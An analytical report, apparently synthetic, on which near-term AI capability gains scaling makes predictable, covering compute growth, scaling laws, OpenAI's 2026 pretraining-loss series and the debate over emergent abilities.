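# Which AI capability gains are secured by near-term scaling, and which remain uncertain

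## What it means to call a capability gain de-risked

A capability gain is an improvement in what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as writing a program or proving a theorem that earlier systems could not. Forecasters can predict some of the gains of the next two years with considerable confidence, because companies are already building the computers that will produce them and researchers have measured how performance changes with more computing. Other gains depend on methods that nobody has yet tried at scale, or that nobody has yet found. The difference matters to anyone who has to prepare for these gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society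 exposed. The dilemma is somewhat less severe for a gain that is almost sure to come, because policymakers can prepare for it without waiting for proof that it will arrive.

The term "de-risked", which describes such a gain, comes from engineering and finance. An engineer de-risks a project by testing the part most likely to fail before spending the rest of the money. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, use the verb in this sense when they write that predictable scaling helps engineers "de-risk investment in exceedingly expensive pretraining runs". The risk is that a developer pays for a larger run and the model does not gain the expected ability. Engineers can reduce that risk if they can predict the payoff beforehand.

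### How current models work

This report is about general-purpose AI models, especially the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models in two stages, and running them for users takes further computing power.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and code, assigning a probability at each point to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the field's many other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from this one process. Pretraining is usually measured by its loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is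 better. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes this as the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. It works most directly on checkable tasks, such as writing code that comes with tests, because they can be scored quickly and reliably.

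Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of this second stage, which can add a lot of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability scale and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering a question or working on a task. A model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, try several solutions and keep the best, or work for hours as an agent that runs commands and reads the results. This can turn a wrong answer into a right one without changing the model's weights.

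To find out what the finished model can do, researchers use benchmarks: fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks wear out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. A capability index gets round this by joining many benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 of them, using a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI explains, the fitting procedure estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark together. With a steepness a for each benchmark, the expected score is

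1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half marks. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses the resulting series for simple forecasts and for detecting sudden accelerations.

### Three conditions

A forecast about any of these measures may rest on firm ground or on very little. A gain counts as de-risked when it meets three conditions:

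1. Committed inputs: investors have financed the chips, power and buildings that the gain needs, and construction is under way.
2. A tested relation: researchers fitted a relation between inputs and ability on some models, and it then held on other models that played no part in the fit.
3. A short reach: the target lies only a little way beyond the range that researchers have measured.

Money that somebody might spend does not count as a committed input. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) described a site that OpenAI and its partners were building at Abilene, which was to hold 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026 at a cost of $22–28 billion. If costs kept growing at the same pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion by 2030, which Nesov thought probably could not happen unless AI had crossed enough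 capability thresholds by then. Only the Abilene site, which was already under construction, counts as committed. A forecast that relies on the $770 billion system is partly circular, because the system is supposed to make AI pay off but would be funded only if AI had already paid off.

Calling a gain de-risked requires a tested relation because a flexible enough curve will fit any set of past results, while predicting the performance of a model that does not yet exist is harder. Developers routinely make such predictions for loss, and Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A gain that needs a new method fails this requirement regardless of funding, since no earlier models used the method and there are no past results to fit.

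People often disagree about whether a gain needs a new method. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan saw nothing to suggest that more compute could make AI agents reliable without new innovations. Ajeya Cotra, who was in conversation with him, asked about a hypothetical agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan replied that such an agent would be very convincing, and he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. The gain would then be de-risked in the engineer's sense, because a costly prototype would show that the method exists and only the price would still have to come down.

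If a scaling relation has held while compute grew a thousandfold, there is good reason to trust it for the next tenfold increase, but much less for another thousandfold. It doesn't help predict progress where the measured score is still zero. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but a bad way to predict progress on tasks it cannot do at all.

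Together, these conditions limit de-risked gains to roughly the next two years, though the cutoff is not exact. One commenter on Nesov's essay expected the current stretch of scaling to stay predictable for another two to four years from 2025, with "unknown unknowns" after that.

### Whether, when and how large

Whether a capability gain comes, when it comes and how large it is are separate questions, and a forecast can be right about one and wrong about another. OpenAI's loss figures are an example. In November 2026 the company published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, fitted a line with one bend to the series and found that loss fell by about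 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A forecaster who extrapolated the previous three years' trend at the end of 2025 would have correctly predicted that the next models would have a lower loss, but would have underestimated the rate of decline by a factor of about seven.

When a capability gain is expected to arrive depends on how fast loss falls. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki puts the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one.

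The bend in the graph may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this worry from the philosopher Toby Ord in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and considers it unlikely but possible because the set of held-out data is small. If Ord is right, the size of the recent gains is uncertain. Their direction is much more certain, and that is what Raschka (2026) takes from the same figures in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

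"How large" a gain is can also mean how much more able the model becomes, which is harder to pin down. A forecaster could know exactly how many points an index will rise without knowing this. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that the Celsius scale does, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. On this view, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 need not be the same size of improvement as the next 22. Lewis's objection seems right, and it limits every claim that a gain is de-risked. Such a claim can cover a score on a named scale, but it covers the practical worth of that score only if somebody has measured how the two are related.

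### Predictable, near and harmless

A capability gain can be fairly predictable without being near. Nesov calculates that if spending on training systems stops growing, cheaper hardware will still increase compute by about 1.4 times a year. At that steady pace, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take about 22 years. Other gains could arrive soon but are hard to predict. According to overfeed.news' summary, Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. That is well within a two-year window, but such advances can't be inferred from committed data centers or fitted curves.

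"De-risked" refers to the chance that a gain fails to arrive, not to whether the gain is harmless. Lorica notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in cybersecurity as well as mathematics. Skill at finding software flaws helps attackers as readily as defenders. Pachocki has responded to the falling loss by proposing that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

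### Three cases

A lower pretraining loss in the next model is the first example of a de-risked gain. The inputs are as firmly committed as they can be, because OpenAI's graph already includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2, and Mowshowitz observes a further gap between the two. The relation between compute and loss is the best tested in the field, and forecasting the next model or two requires only a short extrapolation. Longer forecasts are less certain because nobody knows the floor below which loss cannot fall, which is one of the difficulties that Larsen and colleagues list from Pachocki's post. The size of the gain is also less secure, because better algorithms and data lower the loss too, and nobody can schedule discoveries the way they schedule construction.

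Software tasks several times longer than today's are a more mixed case. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly gaining skills relevant to AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. The same chips and data centers supply the inputs. The upward trend has held across successive models, but its rate has changed. *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

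A horizon four times as long as today's would arrive in about seven months if growth is tenfold a year, and in fifteen months if it is threefold. Both dates fall within two years, so the fourfold gain counts as de-risked even though its date is uncertain. Extending the faster rate over the full two years gives a hundredfold gain, but that extrapolates much too far to count. Epoch AI found that the measured acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can verify an answer automatically, and warns that other work may not have sped up in the same way. The de-risked gain therefore covers longer software tasks with checkable results, not longer projects in general.

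The last case is learning a job over months, as an employee does. A new employee learns whom to ask and which shortcuts backfire, and is far more valuable in the sixth month than in the first. The data centers exist, but nobody knows how much of their capacity this ability would need, or what else it would need, so we can't tell whether the inputs already committed are the ones it requires. No established curve relates this ability to the amount of compute used, so there is no measured range to extrapolate from. If the ability needs a new method, spending more money may not be enough to produce one.

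Such abilities have to be forecast in a different way. Erdil treats the human brain as proof that a learning algorithm of modest size exists for any task people can do, and asks how much computation it might take to find an equally good one. The answer could be anywhere from roughly what the field has already used to about 10^45 operations. In 2025, Erdil spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between, allowed for error in the model, and estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil added that the true figure should be significantly higher, but could not say by how much.

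A gain that fails the conditions may still come soon. Erdil reprints a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics. A forecaster who applied the three conditions in 2016 would have had to call all four abilities uncertain, but AI systems had them by 2025.

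## Compute growth and pretraining loss

Of all the capability gains, lower pretraining loss has the strongest case for being secured by near-term scaling, and that case begins with the growing supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of the group's measurements, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since the Colossus 1 site opened in August 2024. At that pace, the record would grow by a factor of about 3.3 in one year and nearly 11 in two.

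The laboratories' spending has kept up. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the same quarter than in the previous one. Because the mix also shifted to more powerful chips, the total computing power shipped doubled.

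Only part of this compute goes into pretraining. The same chips are used for reinforcement learning, experiments and serving paying users, and in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. A laboratory that wants a bigger pretraining run may therefore have to divert chips from serving customers. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could keep increasing their compute for a while by outbidding other buyers, even if chip production leveled off.

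A large data center takes a year or more to build, so most of the sites that will open in 2027 are probably under construction already. Epoch AI breaks down single-site capacity through 2028, but the later capacity is less secure, because an announcement for late 2028 is closer to a plan than to a committed input such as a half-built site with a power supply.

### What could interrupt the growth

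Most threats to this growth affect 2028 more than 2027. New sites need electricity and the consent of nearby residents. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that American voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November. Such votes can stop a site before construction starts, but they have less effect on one that is nearly finished. Growth also depends on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Three manufacturers make nearly all of it, so trouble at one of them could delay chips that customers have already ordered.

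Financing looks like the most serious threat for the end of the period. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled twice more, it would reach about $640 billion a year by late 2028, and much of that would have to come from investors and lenders. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, concluded in November 2026 that "AI is not yet paying its way". If investors come to agree, companies may cut spending planned for 2028, because they can cancel orders much more easily than they can abandon a nearly finished building.

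Companies might also slow down on purpose. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), describes two proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a common limit on the speed of progress, and Pachocki proposed limits that depend partly on loss. A slowdown would probably delay gains rather than prevent them, because the chips would still exist afterwards. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that moved compute away from capabilities research could later move it back and cause a spike.

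### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. These improvements let a developer reach a lower loss on the same hardware, and researchers count them as if they were extra hardware. If a new training recipe reaches the old result with a tenth of the operations, a run with it has ten times the effective compute of an old run on the same chips.

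In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out where the efficiency gains come from. They collected published model recipes (architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and so on) and public training corpora typical of each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models on combinations of the two, including pairs from different years. Losses are not comparable across different corpora, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, they found that better data had multiplied efficiency by 12.0 and better model design by 3.7.

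The 2019 corpus contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public corpora drew on scrapes from across the web, and their makers trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model.

The two kinds of gain hardly interact. A linear model that adds their effects explains 88% of the variance in the scores, so it is reasonable to multiply the two factors, which gives about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves roughly every 2 to 22 months. The factor of 1.9 implies a halving time of about 13 months, which is within that range, but the range is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence. The earlier paper also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better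 algorithms had.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, two million times the budget of 10^19, and Patel and Han give reasons to doubt that their split would hold at that scale. Data selection matters more for a small model because it has little capacity. A large model can learn from a lot of mediocre text, and aggressive filtering would make it train on the same pages dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger, less filtered corpus. Model design may also matter more than the factor of 3.7 suggests. Much of the research on it made very large runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and tests on small models can't detect that benefit.

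Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of an efficiency gain that depends on scale. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some parts of the network for each token, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. No single number would then describe the gain, and anyone who quotes effective compute would also have to give the scale at which they measured it. Forecasters' conversions of chip counts into effective compute are far less accurate than the counts themselves.

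### The scaling law

Researchers have fitted the relation between these inputs and loss many times. The best-known form is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second and third terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. Everything above E is the reducible loss.

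*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that loss falls as a power law as model size, data and compute increase, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Its fit implied that developers should use most of any additional compute to train a larger model. Hoffmann et al. (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, fitted the formula above, and argued instead that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and far less training data.

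A year later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a harder test. OpenAI fitted a curve to small models that used the same methods as GPT-4 and 10,000 times less compute, and accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training run began. The loss was measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that was held out of training, and the company's 2026 figures also use this kind of text. A cautious forecaster would normally extrapolate much less far than a factor of 10,000. The forecast succeeded partly because the training recipe stayed the same from the small models to the large one.

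An example shows what the law promises. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so compute C is roughly 6ND. The best way to divide a larger budget is to keep the two penalties shrinking together, which means that N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). With ten times the compute, the model should be about 2.8 times as large and the data about 3.5 times as plentiful. Both penalties then shrink by the same factor,

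10^(−ab/(a+b)) = 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70,

so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is E and 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.86. Researchers would see the loss drop by less than 4%, which is one reason small changes in loss deserve attention. The result is not very sensitive to the exact exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the law to data recovered from one of Hoffmann's plots and found somewhat different values, which put the share of reducible loss removed at about 34%.

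If the present trend holds, the computing power of the largest data center should grow roughly tenfold in two years, so the example is about the right size for a forecast to the end of 2028. It leaves out efficiency gains, which would lower the loss further, and competing uses of the chips, which would offset some of the improvement.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Leading developers used to keep their models' losses secret. OpenAI's November 2026 series made it possible to see whether the models people actually use had followed the expected path. Raschka explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 40% gives 0.92. The loss is the average of these values over every token in the test text.

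The chart had 13 named points and one for an unnamed internal model, and 日本時事新聞 lists all of them:

| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
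| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 |

GPT-3.5's loss of 0.986 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

Cotra and Denain left the internal model out when they fitted their line with one bend. The slope they found for the years before the bend, 0.022 a year, averages two quite different periods. Loss fell by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by 0.025 over the next 33 months, to GPT-5.2. It then fell by 0.127 in 11 months. The 2026 rate is far higher than in the long flat stretch, but about twice that of the year before GPT-4. The ratio of seven between the two slopes therefore depends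 a good deal on how one draws the earlier line. A Swedish summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's own range as roughly four to ten times, depending on the fit.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 with a loss of 0.876, lower than that of any model it released during the rest of the year. The model it released a year later was about as good at prediction. Mowshowitz attributes GPT-4.5's score to its size. Large models are expensive to run, and OpenAI got most of its progress in those years from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which loss does not measure. The flat stretch in loss therefore partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell.

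### Why loss fell faster in 2026

The bend may not be real. Toby Ord worries that OpenAI measured loss on code and that newer models train on more code, which would make them improve faster on this test than in general. The best evidence on this point is Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov computed the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, so Ivanov concluded that the choice of code probably doesn't matter much.

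That weakens Ord's explanation but doesn't rule it out. Ivanov's models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and across that range larger models tend to beat smaller ones on any kind of text. Such a correlation could hold even if one company had shifted its training mix towards code partway through its series. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's has a bend at the corresponding time, which gives Ord some indirect support. METR suggests a different reason for the mismatch, which is that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, so their scores can rise while their loss hardly changes.

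Mowshowitz also passes on a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so an uncorrected chart would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. The tokenizer change could not explain a bend in 2026, almost two years later.

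Anthropic's figures are the strongest evidence for the acceleration. After Kaplan published the company's loss curve in December, METR found that the loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic used a different test set, so the two companies' loss levels are not comparable, but a quirk in OpenAI's held-out code can't explain a change in Anthropic's curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the companies may differ partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

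If the acceleration is real, AI may have caused some of it by helping with the research. The timing suggests this effect was small until late in the year. 日本時事新聞 cites an OpenAI report in which the pretraining staff listed the ideas that had mattered most for GPT-6 Astra, and humans had come up with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, or that Codex had supplied an important insight. But 0.105 of the 0.127 drop in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had already happened by GPT-6 Astra. AI could still have sped up work on the earlier models by writing code and running experiments to implement people's ideas. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and only part of it to automation.

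A simpler explanation is that OpenAI fell behind and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then did a series of larger training runs on computing capacity it had not yet fully used. The dates fit, since Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra are five or six months apart and outside estimates put the length of the largest runs at three to four months. gw considers this the leading hypothesis but does not claim that it is definitely true.

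The scaling law allows a rough check on this story, under the generous assumption that Hoffmann's exponents apply to OpenAI's models. The floor E is unknown, so the check uses two guesses, 0.3 and 0.6. GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years after GPT-4, but its base model had only about 1.3 times the effective compute with the lower floor and about 1.7 times with the higher one. With either floor, the base models that OpenAI sold barely grew by this measure while the industry's supply of chips grew severalfold. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the same calculation gives a factor of about 5 with the lower floor and 44 with the higher one.

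For comparison, OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, and the small-scale estimate of efficiency gains is 1.9 times a year, for a combined factor of about 6. If the floor is near 0.3, 2026 was an ordinary year after an unusual pause. If the floor is near 0.6, OpenAI needed more than that factor of 6, and two years of unused research and hardware could have provided the rest. The bend is therefore weak evidence for a new source of progress, though the figures don't rule one out.

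### Loss against compute and loss against time

Loss can follow compute closely without falling steadily over time. If reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is effective compute, then it declines at 0.15 times the rate at which effective compute grows, and that growth rate can vary. Growth slows when a company has trouble with its training runs or prefers models that are cheap to serve, and it jumps when the company finishes a large data center. A forecaster who extrapolates from the dates of past releases is also implicitly forecasting these changes in compute growth.

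OpenAI published dates and losses but not the compute behind each model. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would do a lot to settle the argument. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger runs would explain the acceleration. If they lay below it, better algorithms and data would explain the rest. Until a developer releases such a plot, outsiders can't confirm that the newest models still follow the law, although the GPT-4 forecast and the long record of smaller tests make it likely that they do.

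The explanations also imply different trends for 2027. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of delayed improvements. If larger runs are the cause, the fall can continue for as long as new data centers open. If help from AI is the cause, the fall might get even steeper, because that help would grow as the models improve.

The internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026, only 0.032 above the 0.70 at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the newer rate of 0.156 a year, or in about 17 months at the old rate. Both are within two years, so a loss of 0.70 counts as a de-risked gain whichever explanation is correct, unless OpenAI deliberately stops short of it, though the date remains uncertain by more than a year.

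### Is scaling running out?

Twelve days before OpenAI published its figures, the AI100 panel reported that scaling was reaching its limits. According to Constantin's summary, more compute and data drove the main advances of the past five years, but developers are now running short of new, high-quality data, and compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

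The panel's view was already out of date as a description of pretraining in 2026. OpenAI's loss fell more in 11 months than it had in the almost four years before. The view would have looked much better at the end of 2025, when a comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 would have shown little difference in pretraining. But GPT-4.5 had already shown that OpenAI could get a lower loss by building a larger model. Raschka had argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving and had merely become boring next to reinforcement learning.

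The panel may still be right about the inputs. Companies have so far kept paying the costs, but few people would expect spending to quadruple every year for much longer. If better algorithms produced a large part of the 2026 fall in loss, the panel was right about where progress would come from and wrong only about how much pretraining could still improve.

The shortage of data is the more interesting objection because we can estimate its effect from the scaling law. If no data existed beyond what Chinchilla was trained on, a developer with ten times the compute could only build a larger model. The penalty for finite data would stay the same, so the extra compute would remove about 18% of the reducible loss instead of 30%. The next factor of ten would remove only about 10% of what is left. Progress would slow gradually, with each new data center adding less than the last.

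Developers are trying to avoid this with synthetic data, which is text written by models to train other models. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend a corpus without making the model worse. They have no particular reason to think it fails, but they point out that the stock of internet text is not growing and that careful selection can improve a fixed collection only so much. If synthetic text works about as well as human text, D can keep growing along with N, and developers can still expect something close to the 30%.

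## Why a predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

A developer who knows that ten times the compute will remove about 30% of the reducible loss still doesn't know what the new model will be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and any one ability affects very few of those tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and a new model learns to multiply, raising the probability it assigns to the right answer from 1% to 99%. The loss on that token falls by ln 99, or about 4.6, but the average over the whole text falls by less than 0.0005. That change would be too small to notice next to the 0.127 drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

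Downstream tasks are the tasks that people want models to do, such as answering exam questions or writing programs. A downstream scaling law is a formula that predicts scores on these tasks from loss or compute. Attempts to find such laws have had mixed results, partly because of how benchmarks convert a model's probabilities into scores.

### From a probability to a score

Multiple-choice questions show where the predictability goes. Schaeffer and colleagues ran five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the whole calculation:

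1. The model gives the correct answer a log-probability, in competition with everything else it might have written.
2. Exponentiating that number gives an ordinary probability.
3. The examiner discards everything except the listed choices and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
4. The model gets the mark if the correct choice has the largest share.

At each stage, the researchers measured how strongly the result on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used the log-probability. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities doesn't change the order of the models, so it didn't weaken the correlations. After the rescaling, only about 40% of the questions stayed above 0.75, and even fewer did when the researchers scored answers as right or wrong.

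Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on how much probability a model gives each wrong option. Suppose a model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. More compute usually makes the correct choice more likely, but it tends to make the wrong ones more likely too, and for a given probability on the correct choice, the probability on the others can vary by many orders of magnitude. A forecaster would therefore also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues thought this might be possible and left it to future work.

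Giving credit only for a perfect answer also loses information when answers are long. If a problem takes n steps and the model independently gets each step right with probability p, its chance of success is p^n.

| Accuracy per step | Ten steps, all correct | A hundred steps, all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | effectively 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
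| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 is a modest improvement, but it takes a model from usually failing the ten-step problem to nearly always solving it. On a test of 200 hundred-step problems, a model would be expected to solve none at 0.90, about one at 0.95 and more than 70 at 0.99. Someone who recorded only the final score would see almost no improvement for a long time and then a sudden jump.

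The formula assumes, not quite accurately, that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them. A model that checks its work will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and so will one whose mistakes are concentrated in a few problems that it misinterprets from the start.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Such leaps became a research topic in 2022, a history recounted in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024). In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They graphed abilities including logical argumentation, understanding sports and recognizing figures of speech. If abilities really arrive in such leaps, curves fitted to small models could not predict them.

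Rushing and Gomez-Lavin complain that the definition is very broad. By that standard almost everything a child learns is emergent, since language, for example, is absent at first and present later. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used a narrower definition in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, where an emergent ability has to appear both sharply and unpredictably. They argued that both features came mainly from the choice of metric. Their main case was arithmetic by the GPT models. When they scored answers as entirely right or entirely wrong, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same kind of task by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to reach the right answer, the jump disappeared. They also produced apparent emergence in vision models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

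The metric objection is right that a sudden rise in a score is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model. It is less useful to anyone who has to prepare for the ability, because for some tasks the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and that score does jump. If one digit of a sum is wrong, the answer is useless, even though its edit distance from the correct answer is small. An intrusion into a computer network may likewise need every step to work.

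The objection suggests measuring accuracy per step, projecting it, and calculating when whole answers will start to be correct. This works if someone can identify the steps, but it doesn't work everywhere. In their later study, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a smoother metric failed to restore predictability on multiple-choice questions. The metric was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. It was no real improvement on the rescaled probabilities because it also depends on the probabilities given to wrong answers. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) also cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent".

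### Averages and single tasks

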